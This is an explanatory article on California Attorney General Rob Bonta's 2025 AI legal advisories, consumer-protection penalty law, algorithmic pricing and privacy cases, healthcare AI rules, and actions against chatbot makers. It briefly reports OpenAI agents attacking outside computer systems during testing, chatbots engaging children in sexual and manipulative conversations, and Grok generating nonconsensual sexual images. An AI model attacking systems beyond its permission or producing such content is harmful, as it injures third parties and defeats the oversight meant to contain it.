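# California Attorney General Rob Bonta's AI legal advisories and consumer enforcement

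## The Attorney General's powers and the general AI advisory of January 2025

Rob Bonta is the Attorney General of California, the elected official who heads the state's Department of Justice and enforces state law in court. On 13 January 2025 his office published two legal advisories explaining how it interprets the law as it applies to artificial intelligence, one for businesses in general and one for health care. In both, Bonta took the position that existing California laws, many of them decades old, apply to companies that develop, sell or use AI. He has since sent warning letters to chatbot companies, opened investigations of AI developers and, on 16 November 2026, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over AI agents that attacked outside computer systems during testing.

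Bonta, a Democrat, has been attorney general since 2021. CBS News's *California attorney general race pits Rob Bonta against Michael Gates* (2026) calls the position the state's top law enforcement post. He won another term on 3 November 2026, according to the Daily Bruin's *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (2026). The plaintiff in his consumer cases is "the People of the State of California", so he can sue without first finding a customer who lost money. Before suing, he can issue an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for documents or answers. District attorneys and some city attorneys share much of his consumer-protection power. He also oversees charities, including the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

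An advisory is a weaker instrument than any of these. To make a binding regulation, a California agency has to publish a proposal, take public comments and get the text approved by the state's Office of Administrative Law. Bonta's office did none of that, so nobody can "violate" the advisory, and a judge is free to disagree with it. CSAC's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Artificial Intelligence Legal Advisories* (2025), a bulletin of the state's association of counties, quotes the press release's modest statement of purpose: the documents "remind consumers of their rights" and advise businesses about their obligations. "The fifth-largest economy in the world is not the wild west," Bonta said more bluntly, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney General Warns Businesses on AI Compliance* (2025).

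Still, a company would be unwise to ignore the advisory. It shows which arguments the state's lawyers are ready to make, and it probably makes it harder for a company to claim ignorance later, which matters because judges consider willfulness when they set penalties.

### The Unfair Competition Law

Most of the general advisory relies on the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which begins at section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code. It bans "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". The state has to prove only one of the three, as Presiding Justice McConnell explained for a California appeals court in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022).

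Under the "unlawful" branch, a court treats a violation of another law as unfair competition as well. If a company records its customers' phone calls without their consent, which the state's wiretapping law forbids, the Attorney General can sue under section 17200, prove the wiretapping violation and collect UCL penalties for it. He can do the same with violations of a housing or lending law. This allowed Bonta's office to address so many subjects in the advisory when California had no general AI statute.

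The "unfair" branch also covers practices that no other law specifically forbids. Under the usual tests, which the office gives in the advisory, a practice is unfair if its harm outweighs its usefulness, or if it offends public policy, is immoral or oppressive, or causes substantial injury.

"Fraudulent" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. The state must show that members of the public are likely to be deceived, but it need not show that anyone intended to cheat or that any particular person was deceived. Even a literally true statement can be fraudulent if it tends to mislead. Courts normally ask how a reasonable consumer would understand the statement, but when a company aims its message at a narrower group, such as doctors, they ask how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

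A companion statute, the False Advertising Law (section 17500 onward), covers much of the same conduct. It bans statements to the public that the seller knows, or would know with reasonable care, are untrue or misleading. A vendor that never tested its product therefore has a weak defense if it argues that it did not know its claims were false.

Bonta's office also asserts in the advisory that a business may be liable for supplying an AI product when it knows, or should know, that others will use the product to break the law. Developers have some grounds to contest this. In *Emery v. Visa* (2002), a California appeals court refused to hold Visa liable under the UCL for merchants who marketed foreign lottery tickets, because Visa had neither taken part in the marketing nor controlled it. It is an open question how far "should know" extends for a company that sells a general-purpose model to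 millions of strangers.

If the state wins, a judge can order an injunction, which McConnell's opinion describes as the primary remedy, and restitution, meaning the return of money to the people who lost it. Only public prosecutors can also seek civil penalties, which the defendant pays to the state without any criminal conviction. These are capped at $2,500 per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 17206* (2026). The False Advertising Law has an identical cap, and the two penalties add up, so a single deceptive advertisement can cost up to $5,000. Once the state proves a violation, the judge must impose some penalty but can choose the amount.

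### How a court counts violations

The penalty is capped at $2,500 per violation, but the statutes do not define what counts as one violation. Whether the penalty is trivial for a large company therefore depends on how violations are counted. The pelvic-mesh case shows how large the total can get.

In 2016 the Attorney General sued Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon over surgical mesh, alleging that instruction leaflets and marketing hid serious long-term risks. After a nine-week trial without a jury, the judge counted every quantifiable instance in which the company had circulated a deceptive message and found 153,351 UCL violations and 121,844 False Advertising Law violations. The UCL count included 35,343 instruction leaflets and 29,011 visits to the product website and its subpages. The judge set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half of what the state had requested, citing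 the gravity of the harm, its 17-year duration and the parent company's net worth of $70.4 billion. The penalties totaled $343,993,750.

The appeals court did not change the counting method, but it struck nearly $42 million in penalties for sales talks and similar events because the state had no evidence of what the company's representatives said at them. That left $302 million (Associated Press, 2022). In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, the company's lawyers, Loeb, Shaw and colleagues (2022), asked the US Supreme Court to review the case. They argued that Ethicon had no fair notice of a penalty this size, because California courts decide what a "violation" is case by case and many of the leaflets counted toward the total may never have reached a doctor or patient. In February 2023, the Court declined to hear the case.

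Counting website visits as violations could expose a software company to very large penalties. If 100,000 Californians open a page that makes a false claim about an AI product, and a judge counts each visit under both statutes, the theoretical maximum is $500 million. A judge is unlikely to impose that much for an ordinary exaggeration, but the possibility gives the state strong leverage in settlement talks.

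### What the general advisory covers

The general advisory, *Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing California Laws to Artificial Intelligence*, goes through the state's laws by subject and first addresses false claims about AI itself. In the office's reading, a company may break the UCL if it advertises a capability that its system lacks, describes a service as fully automated when people do part of the work (or the reverse), or claims without basis that a system is accurate, outperforms humans or is free from bias.

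The office says that deepfakes, voice clones and chatbots that present people or events that never existed are likely to be deceptive, and that failing to disclose that AI made a piece of media would also be deceptive in many contexts. Using AI to copy a person's voice or likeness without consent, or to impersonate someone in order to defraud or threaten, violates older statutes that aren't specific to AI, and those violations are also actionable under the UCL.

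On competition, the office points to AI systems that set prices. Two firms that agree on a price break antitrust law whether they do so in person or through shared software. The office also takes the more aggressive position that even inadvertent harm to competition from an AI system may violate California's competition laws.

The advisory's discrimination section relies on two civil-rights statutes. The Unruh Civil Rights Act bars businesses from discriminating against customers on grounds such as race, sex, disability and immigration status. The Fair Employment and Housing Act similarly bars discrimination by employers and landlords. Bonta's office notes that AI systems have incorporated social biases into their decisions, and that a business that turns someone down may have to give them specific reasons, even when AI made the decision.

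Much of the rest of the advisory covers privacy law. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives people rights to know, correct, delete and limit the use of the personal information that businesses hold about them. "Personal information" includes inferences, so a model's guess that a shopper is pregnant or short of money is covered much as the shopper's address would be. A business may collect and use data only as far as is reasonably necessary and proportionate for the purpose for which it collected the data, or for another purpose compatible with the original context. A company that gathered customer messages to answer complaints therefore cannot assume that it may train a model on them. A 2024 amendment confirms that the CCPA's protections also apply to personal information inside AI systems capable of reproducing it. The state's wiretapping law, the California Invasion of Privacy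 Act, generally requires the consent of everyone on a confidential call. A company that lets an AI tool transcribe customer calls, or trains a model on the recordings, must consider both laws.

The advisory also lists newly passed AI statutes, including laws on election deepfakes and training data disclosure. It closes by stating that other laws, including tort and public nuisance law, apply equally to AI, and that the involvement of AI is no defence to liability under any law.

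### One product under several laws

In a hypothetical case, a company sells landlords a tool that scores rental applicants, and the company promises on its website that the scores are free from bias. The tool rejects a noticeably higher share of Black applicants than of white ones.

The promise alone is a problem if the company never tested for bias, because the claim then had no basis and the company would have discovered this with reasonable care. The False Advertising Law and the "fraudulent" branch of the UCL both fit. Since the customers are landlords, a court would ask what a reasonable landlord would have understood "free from bias" to mean. The vendor could argue that professionals discount such slogans, but Ethicon made a similar argument about doctors and lost.

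No one in this example set out to reject Black tenants, so the state would challenge the rejections on the basis of disparate impact, meaning disproportionate harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral, whatever the intent. The choice of statute matters because the Unruh Act generally requires intentional discrimination, as the California Supreme Court held in *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors XIV* (1991), a case about a landlord's minimum-income rule. The Fair Employment and Housing Act does not require intent in housing cases. Under that act, the landlord would have to show that the screening is necessary to the business and actually serves its intended purpose, and the court would consider whether a less discriminatory method would work as well. The landlord would have difficulty defending the screening if its vendor could not explain what drives the scores.

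If the landlord loses on that point, the housing violation also exposes it to civil penalties under the "unlawful" branch of the UCL. With 20,000 screened applicants and one violation for each, the maximum penalty would be $50 million. The vendor may also be liable for supplying the tool, particularly if it kept selling it after landlords complained about the pattern.

The CCPA applies less fully to tenant screening than a reader of the advisory might expect. An applicant's score counts as personal information because it is an inference, and using shopping or location data that people provided for other purposes would raise the compatibility problem. But the CCPA exempts activity that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates, and that act covers many tenant-screening reports. A rejected applicant may get more use from the federal rights to learn that a report led to the refusal and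 to dispute its contents.

### The vagueness objection

The advisory gives developers few specific instructions. Bonta's office tells companies to test and validate their systems and have them audited "as appropriate", but does not specify who should do the audit, what they should measure or what result would be good enough. Gizmodo summarized the office's view of deceptive and discriminatory AI as "all of that stuff is probably illegal". In *California AG Issues Two AI Legal Advisories* (2025), the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte saw in the document a willingness to "push the limits" of existing law. The first principle it drew from the advisory for clients was to use AI "responsibly, ethically, and safely", which is hard to turn into a compliance checklist.

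The "unfair" branch has the same basic problem. In *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), the California Supreme Court acknowledged that the test for unfairness in consumer cases was unsettled. A company could weigh harm against usefulness in good faith, be found liable years later and face a penalty multiplied by its number of customers. Loeb and colleagues' complaint about fair notice concerned the counting of penalties, not AI, but it applies at least as strongly to a technology whose harms developers often discover after release.

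California's courts answer that the breadth is deliberate. McConnell quotes the state's Supreme Court on the "broad and open-ended language" of these statutes, which lets judges reach "any novel or creative scheme". If the legislature had instead listed each forbidden practice, the list would always have lagged behind new schemes.

That reply shows that the law can apply to AI, but not how a developer can comply with it. How much this matters depends on the legal theory the state uses. False claims, housing discrimination and misuse of personal data each have their own statutes and case law, which give a company definite rules to follow. The demand for audits is also clearer than it looks. Skipping an audit is not in itself an offence under the advisory, but it may become evidence that the company failed to take reasonable care over what it told the public. The objection is strongest where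 the state would rely on unfairness alone.

### Pricing and privacy cases since the advisory

Bonta's algorithm-related cases have mostly relied on the firmer legal grounds. The largest, which predates the advisory, concerns RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Bonta and the US Department of Justice sued in August 2024, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures $625,000 Settlements with RealPage and Holland*. A January 2025 complaint added landlords as defendants. The states allege that competing landlords gave RealPage's system confidential rent data, knowing it would use the data to recommend prices to their rivals, and that each accepted this because it benefited from the others' data. Landlords could then keep rents up when they would normally have cut them.

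Greystar, the largest landlord in the United States, settled with California and eight other states for $7 million in November 2025. The settlement bars it from using pricing algorithms that draw on rivals' sensitive data and from attending RealPage-hosted meetings of competing landlords, according to *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7 Million Settlement with Greystar* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Bonta compared the software to "smoke-filled backroom deals". Greystar denied wrongdoing and admitted no liability, Legal Newsline reported. In June 2026, a second landlord, LivCor, agreed to pay the same sum and help the states against the remaining defendants, according to *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7 Million Settlement with Property Management Company LivCor* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

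These are small amounts. Greystar manages nearly 950,000 units nationwide, so its payment, shared among nine states, works out to a little over $7 a unit. The restrictions on the software probably matter more. RealPage is still fighting the states' claims, arguing that its settlement with the federal government leaves them nothing to litigate. The states have asked the court to reject that argument, as Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports.

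On 27 January 2026 Bonta opened an inquiry into surveillance pricing, in which a business uses what it knows about a customer to set an individual price. According to *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), his office wrote to companies with a large online presence in retail, groceries and hotels. It asked how they use browsing history, location, demographics and inferences to set prices, what they disclose about it and what pricing experiments they have run. As background, the office cites a Consumer Reports investigation of the delivery company Instacart that found some grocery prices differed by as much as 23% between customers. Instacart has since said that it no longer offers the technology that allowed this.

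The legal theory comes from the CCPA's purpose limitation, which ties the use of personal data to what consumers would reasonably expect. A shopper who gives a grocer an address for delivery may not expect the grocer to use it to estimate how much the shopper would pay for eggs. No court has ruled on the theory in this inquiry, and the office appears to have announced no lawsuit or settlement from the inquiry as of early December 2026.

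But it has used the same principle against General Motors. The state alleged that from 2020 to 2024, GM sold the location and driving data of hundreds of thousands of Californians to two data brokers, which wanted it to build driver ratings for insurers. GM had collected the data through OnStar, its service for directions and emergency help, and GM's privacy policy said that it did not sell such data. The settlement of 8 May 2026 includes $12.75 million in civil penalties, then the largest under the CCPA, and bars GM from selling driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. In *Consumers Must Be in the Driver's Seat* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office calls this the state's first case to enforce data minimization, the rule against keeping and using more data than the original purpose requires.

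The ratings did not raise anyone's premiums in California, where insurers may not use driving data to set rates. So the case concerned the sale and retention of data, and the state did not have to prove that any algorithm had treated a driver badly. This focus on data also makes the case relevant to AI developers. In *California Announces Largest CCPA Penalty to Date*, the law firm Akin advised businesses to review their privacy disclosures before reusing existing datasets for AI.

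Other recent CCPA settlements have less to do with algorithms. Lyft agreed to pay $1.8 million in October 2026 over an allegation that its app gave riders no way to opt out of the sale of their personal information (California Attorney General's Office, *Privacy Rights Can't Be Left in the Rearview*, 2026).

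## The healthcare AI advisory

The second advisory from Bonta's office is for healthcare providers, insurers, vendors and investors. Medicine is a licensed profession and the state pays for much of it, so the office can use statutes here that don't apply to an ordinary software company.

In a letter to the US Department of Health and Human Services, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) repeated the advisory's five examples of conduct that could be unlawful:

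- An insurer uses AI to deny claims in a way that overrides doctors' views about necessary treatment.
- A provider uses generative AI to draft notes, messages or medical orders that contain errors, including errors based on racial stereotypes.
- A provider uses past claims data to predict who should get services, so that patients who had little access to care before are refused it again.
- A clinic double-books a patient's appointment because software predicts that this "type of person" tends not to turn up.
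- A provider or insurer weighs the costs and benefits of treating disabled patients with a system that undervalues their lives.

Software overrules a doctor only in the first example. In the third and fourth, the software's prediction may be quite accurate, and the legal problem is who bears the consequences.

### Who may make a medical decision

California licenses only humans to practice medicine. Its ban on the corporate practice of medicine also prohibits companies from practicing medicine or controlling a doctor's clinical judgment. The attorney general's office interprets this to mean that a company may break the ban if it lets software decide on treatment or override a clinician. This is presumably why the advisory addresses investors, who often own the companies that manage medical practices.

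SB 1120, a state law in force since January 2025, sets explicit rules for utilization review, in which a health plan decides whether care is medically necessary. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), software may not deny, delay or modify care based even partly on medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own circumstances. The ban does not mention approvals, so a plan can probably still automate those.

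A plan that uses software anywhere in the process must also meet eleven conditions:

- The software bases its determination on the patient's medical history, the circumstances the provider describes and other relevant clinical records.
- It does not rely solely on data about a group.
- Its criteria comply with state and federal law.
- It does not supplant the provider's decision-making.
- Its use does not discriminate unlawfully, directly or indirectly.
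- The plan applies it fairly and equitably.
- State regulators can inspect it.
- The plan discloses its use and oversight in written policies.
- The plan periodically reviews its performance and revises it for accuracy.
- Patient data serves only its stated purpose.
- The software does not directly or indirectly harm the patient.

The last condition has no exception for a plan that took reasonable care. Regulators can fine a plan for each failure, and the law firm Reed Smith expects the Attorney General could also try to pursue violations under the Unfair Competition Law. When a plan refuses care, it must give the requesting doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The statute sets no minimum time for the review. To show that a reviewing doctor was merely signing off on the software's recommendations, a regulator would need internal evidence such as time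 logs.

The legislature has since written similar rules for hospitals and clinics. AB 1979, which became law on 30 September 2026 according to CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* explains that healthcare facilities will have to take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use AI recommendations. Providers also may not use AI to "independently perform" clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026). The office had inferred much of this from licensing law in its advisory, but courts will now have statutory text to apply.

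AB 489, written by state Assembly member Mia Bonta, the Attorney General's wife, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), forbids terms in an AI product's advertising or behavior that imply a licensed human clinician is giving the advice. A chatbot that introduces itself as "Dr. Lee, psychologist" would violate the law, and the company that built it could also be in violation. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, which avoids some of the uncertainty over counting violations that arose in the Johnson & Johnson case.

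The licensing boards, rather than the Attorney General, are primarily responsible for enforcing AB 489. The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* says the board plans to review websites, advertising and chatbots and to respond with cease-and-desist letters, citations or formal discipline. Discipline has little effect on a software company without a license, but the boards can also ask a court for an injunction. No board appears to have announced an AB 489 case as of early December 2026.

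A broader bill, SB 903, would have banned companies from offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026). AB 489 still restricts how such a chatbot may present itself.

### The disparate-impact test

Section 11135 of the Government Code bars discrimination in programs that the state runs or funds. It applies to most hospitals because they take payments from Medi-Cal, the state's health program for low-income people. Like the Fair Employment and Housing Act, it covers disparate impact.

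A case under the section has up to three stages. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice has a disparate impact. The defendant must then justify the practice. Under the advisory, as quoted by Reed Smith, the use of the AI system must be "necessary for achieving a compelling, legitimate, and nondiscriminatory purpose", and the supporting evidence may not be hypothetical or speculative. If the defendant meets this standard, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory method would serve the purpose as well.

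The first stage is harder to meet than it sounds. In *Darensburg v. Metropolitan Transportation Commission* (2011), a federal appeals court rejected a section 11135 claim by San Francisco Bay Area bus riders who objected to a plan that favored rail. They had shown that minorities made up a larger share of bus riders than of rail riders, but this did not establish whom the plan itself would harm.

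The best-known evidence of bias in a healthcare algorithm would pass that stage more easily. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The study used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software gave each patient a risk score and automatically marked those above the 97th percentile as candidates for the program.

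At that cutoff, the Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and the white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. This happened because the software's designers had used a patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for illness. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, largely because they had less access to care. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

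Under section 11135, a plaintiff with these figures could identify a neutral practice (ranking patients by predicted cost) that causes a large disproportionate harm. The hospital would answer that the scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups and that controlling costs is a legitimate aim. A judge might well accept that aim, but the hospital would have more difficulty showing that the practice was "necessary", since the program existed to help people with complex health needs and cost was only a proxy for those needs.

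The hospital would probably lose at the third stage in any case, because the plaintiff could point to a strong example of a less discriminatory alternative. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost, the measured bias fell by 84%. The hospital also could not defend itself by pointing out that the original software excluded race from its inputs, because the disparity came from the choice of what to predict.

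### The inquiry into hospital algorithms

Bonta had begun asking hospitals about such tools more than two years before the advisory. On 31 August 2022 he wrote to the chief executives of 30 California hospitals. According to the California Hospital Association, he asked for a list of all the commercial software they used for making clinical decisions, managing patient populations, scheduling, and payment. He also asked what each tool was for, which policies and training governed its use, and who was responsible for checking that it had no disparate impact. The hospitals had until 15 October to answer (Mintz, 2022).

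Bonta offered the hospitals confidentiality in exchange for the information, and his office refused to name them, according to KFF Health News' *After Election Win, California's AG Turns to Investigating Hospital Algorithms*. The hospital association replied that bias had "absolutely no place" in medical treatment and declined to comment further. KFF Health News also described an older type of tool that used race as an input. One such tool, used by urologists, estimated a lower likelihood of kidney stones for Black patients with flank pain, and its developers had not explained why.

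In the advisory, the office called the inquiry ongoing. Its February 2026 letter described some results from an initial analysis. Many hospitals reported relying on a vendor's own assessment that its tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how the vendor had built the model because important details were proprietary. Some had removed race or identifying details from their data but reported no internal check on whether this reduced or perpetuated bias.

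In a lawsuit, a hospital that has only its vendor's word that a tool is fair would have trouble producing the non-speculative evidence the advisory demands. The office did not say how many of the 30 hospitals reported each problem, and confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking. As of early December 2026, the office does not appear to have announced any lawsuit or settlement from the inquiry.

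### The charge of overreach

Reed Smith wrote that the office takes an "expansive view" of how healthcare AI could break existing law. The firm's most substantial concern is about tools that work much better for some patients than for others, such as software that detects a disease reliably in one group and poorly in another. The firm warned that blanket duties not to discriminate could harm the patients such a tool would have helped, if hospitals withhold it from everyone.

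The three-stage test partly addresses this concern. A hospital could use the software where it works and give other patients the best conventional examination. A plaintiff would have to propose an alternative that serves the purpose equally well with less disparity, and withdrawing a useful tool would rarely qualify. The firm's concern is stronger for the requirement of a "compelling" purpose and solid evidence, since a small clinic can't easily run a validation study for each product it buys.

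Bonta's office bases its case mainly on the high stakes and on how little hospitals can see of the AI tools they use. "When AI gets it wrong in healthcare, the consequences can be deadly," Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration's Proposed Slashing of Healthcare AI Transparency* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The advisory's double-booking example has a precedent. According to the office, the University of California, San Francisco reported that software for predicting missed appointments had led to more double-booking of poorer and marginalized patients. A patient who misses appointments for lack of transport may then get a worse appointment and have less reason to come back.

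The office wrote the letter to oppose a December 2025 proposal by the federal health department to drop a requirement for "model cards". Developers who want federal certification for their health-records software have had to supply these cards, which describe an AI tool's intended use, training data, testing and known risks. The department argued that most clinicians lack the time or background to use the cards, and that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. Bonta replied that hospitals had told his office they needed such information. He also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. The survey suggests that buyers want better cards, but it is weak evidence that anyone reads them.

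California's SB 503, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers of AI that supports clinical decisions to tell healthcare providers what data they trained it on, how they tested it, and what risks of bias they know of or could foresee. Reed Smith expects providers to welcome this, because developers have generally been unwilling to share the information. Developers and providers must both make reasonable efforts to identify biased systems and take reasonable steps to reduce the bias. This standard is less strict than the advisory's reading of section 11135, which SB 503 supplements, and gives hospitals a clearer idea of what to do.

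### Patient data and health chatbots

The advisory's third main legal basis is the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA), which prohibits healthcare providers, health plans and their contractors from selling medical information, using it for marketing or sharing it for purposes unnecessary to a patient's care, with some exceptions. A hospital therefore needs an exception or the patients' authorization to give an AI developer identifiable records for training. The act also treats some businesses that employ no doctors as healthcare providers, including companies whose apps store medical information for consumers.

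It was less clear how the CMIA applied to a chatbot that a person consults about symptoms. AB 1979 also addresses this. The August 2026 version, summarized by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), covers what a user tells a health chatbot and what the chatbot infers about the user's physical or mental health. A company that offers such a chatbot to diagnose, treat or manage a medical condition, or to manage health information, counts as a healthcare provider under the CMIA.

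According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the change would "clarify" the law, which fits Bonta's view that the older statute already applied. A company sued over its conduct before 2027 could argue instead that legislators would not have amended a statute that was already clear. The August text defined a health chatbot partly by how its maker markets it, so a general-purpose chatbot may fall outside the new provision even if its users ask it about their health every day.

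## Warnings and investigations over chatbots, children and sexual images

Bonta first responded to reports that chatbots were harming teenagers by writing to the companies. A company breaks no law by ignoring a warning letter. The letter's main legal effect is to put the company on notice, which, as with the advisories, makes it harder to claim ignorance if a court later asks what the company knew. For example, a company might tell parents that its chatbot is suitable for teenagers. If it repeats that claim after attorneys general have told it about sexual conversations between the chatbot and children, it can hardly say it had no reason for doubt.

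On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general, including Bonta, wrote to Meta, OpenAI and other AI companies. They warned of chatbots that respond to children with "sexually suggestive conversations and emotionally manipulative behavior", according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. They singled out Meta, whose chatbots had reportedly flirted and engaged in "romantic role-play" with children, and wrote that this appeared to break their jurisdictions' criminal laws. The letter ended, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." Meta declined to comment, but around the same time it introduced controls meant to keep its chatbots from discussing suicide, eating disorders and inappropriate romance with teenagers.

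The letter gave Meta clear notice about its own products. Other recipients could more easily argue that the examples told them little about theirs.

On 5 September 2025 Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, the Attorney General of Delaware, wrote to OpenAI's board about ChatGPT. They cited the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian after prolonged conversations with the chatbot, and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," they wrote. They asked for more information about OpenAI's safety precautions and governance, and said they expected the company to fix problems immediately where appropriate. The Californian's parents had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August.

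The letter's effect on OpenAI is hard to determine. The company launched parental controls later that September, but it had announced them three days before the letter. Its protections have grown since. In a letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2026) described ChatGPT for Teens, a version that users aged 13 to 17 get automatically, with stronger default protections on self-harm, violence and sexual content. Parents can receive notifications in high-risk situations. OpenAI's rules for its models also forbid romantic engagement with minors and claims that ChatGPT is human. The company did not mention the attorneys general as a reason for any of these measures, and it was also facing lawsuits and new legislation.

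### Charity oversight and the OpenAI agreement

Bonta and Jennings had leverage over OpenAI that the other attorneys general lacked. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A charity has no shareholders who can sue if its directors misuse its assets, so the law makes the attorney general responsible for doing so. Jennings had this authority because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, and Bonta had it because OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco and California's charity statute also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in the state.

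At the time of the September letter, OpenAI needed both officials' cooperation. It had originally planned to remove the nonprofit from oversight of its commercial business, and Jennings had opened a review in October 2024. OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the two offices. It then proposed to keep the nonprofit in control and turn the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a public mission alongside its shareholders' interests. In their letter, Bonta and Jennings told the board that this plan was "subject to review", according to Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?*. They also said OpenAI's charitable mission already required safe deployment.

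The result was an agreement, the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October 2025. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI made these commitments on safety:

- On safety and security issues, the new corporation's directors may consider only the mission, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the nonprofit, with an effective right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety and security.
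- The committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, may not sit on the corporation's board but may attend all its meetings.
- OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others".

The agreement's last commitment comes closest to the September letter, but it is weak because it sets no standard for the measures, so OpenAI could comply while doing very little. The other four are more precise, but they govern who makes decisions and on what grounds, without specifying what those decisions should be.

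The agreement also lets Bonta continue to monitor OpenAI. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission or a move of either headquarters out of California. His office can hire experts to review such changes at the nonprofit's expense. The agreement gives him no express veto, but either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone.

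Bonta defended the outcome in a statement to Fortune (2025), saying that safety would have priority and that his office had secured concessions that "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". Jennings said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups, thinks the agreement protects too little. It wrote to Bonta in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the groups believe the trial evidence showed conflicts of interest among OpenAI's leaders and poor accounting for the nonprofit's assets, which they value at $180 billion or more. They asked Bonta to commission an independent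 valuation before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and to examine whether the nonprofit's board is independent enough. A year earlier, OpenAI had rejected similar criticism in a petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), addressed to Bonta, says the petition "advances serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

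One coalition member also alleged that OpenAI withheld important facts while seeking Bonta's approval. This may be the most consequential charge, because Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI's information being accurate and omitting nothing material. Proof of a serious omission could give him much stronger grounds to reopen the deal than the complaint that he should have bargained harder.

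The safety terms have had some effect. Not For Private Gain, a group that opposed the restructuring, called the final version "a substantial improvement" on the first plan in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). In a later review, Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and that its questions had held up others. But the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation, and it could not establish whether the committee had played any part in the decisions that preceded the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on outside systems. The agreement also required that, by late October 2026, a second director sit only on the nonprofit's board. As of September, OpenAI had not named one.

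Outsiders therefore know that the committee can delay a release, but not how often it should have done so. Bonta has a better chance of finding out because he can ask about it at the quarterly meetings.

### Grok and sexual images

In January 2026 Bonta moved faster against xAI, Musk's AI company. Users had been taking ordinary photographs of women and children from the internet and using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to "undress" them or place them in sexual scenes. Bonta announced an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later.

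Bonta had already joined 47 other attorneys general in August 2025 in sending letters to search and payment companies, asking what they were doing to limit nonconsensual deepfake pornography, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* (2025). Unlike xAI, whose own model was generating such images, those companies only help people find or pay for them.

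A cease-and-desist letter is a firmer kind of warning. It identifies conduct that the sender considers illegal and demands that it stop, although only a court can compel the company to obey. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) lists the laws he invoked:

- Section 1708.86 of the Civil Code, on sexually explicit digital images of people who did not consent.
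- Section 311 onward of the Penal Code, on child sexual abuse material.
- Section 647(j)(4) of the Penal Code, on distributing intimate images without consent.
- The Unfair Competition Law.

Bonta gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing about the problem. Two weeks before he announced the investigation, AB 621 took effect and strengthened the first of these laws by expanding liability for deepfake pornography. The lawyer Sam Dordulian told The Markup (2026) that xAI and Musk's social network, X, appeared to be violating it.

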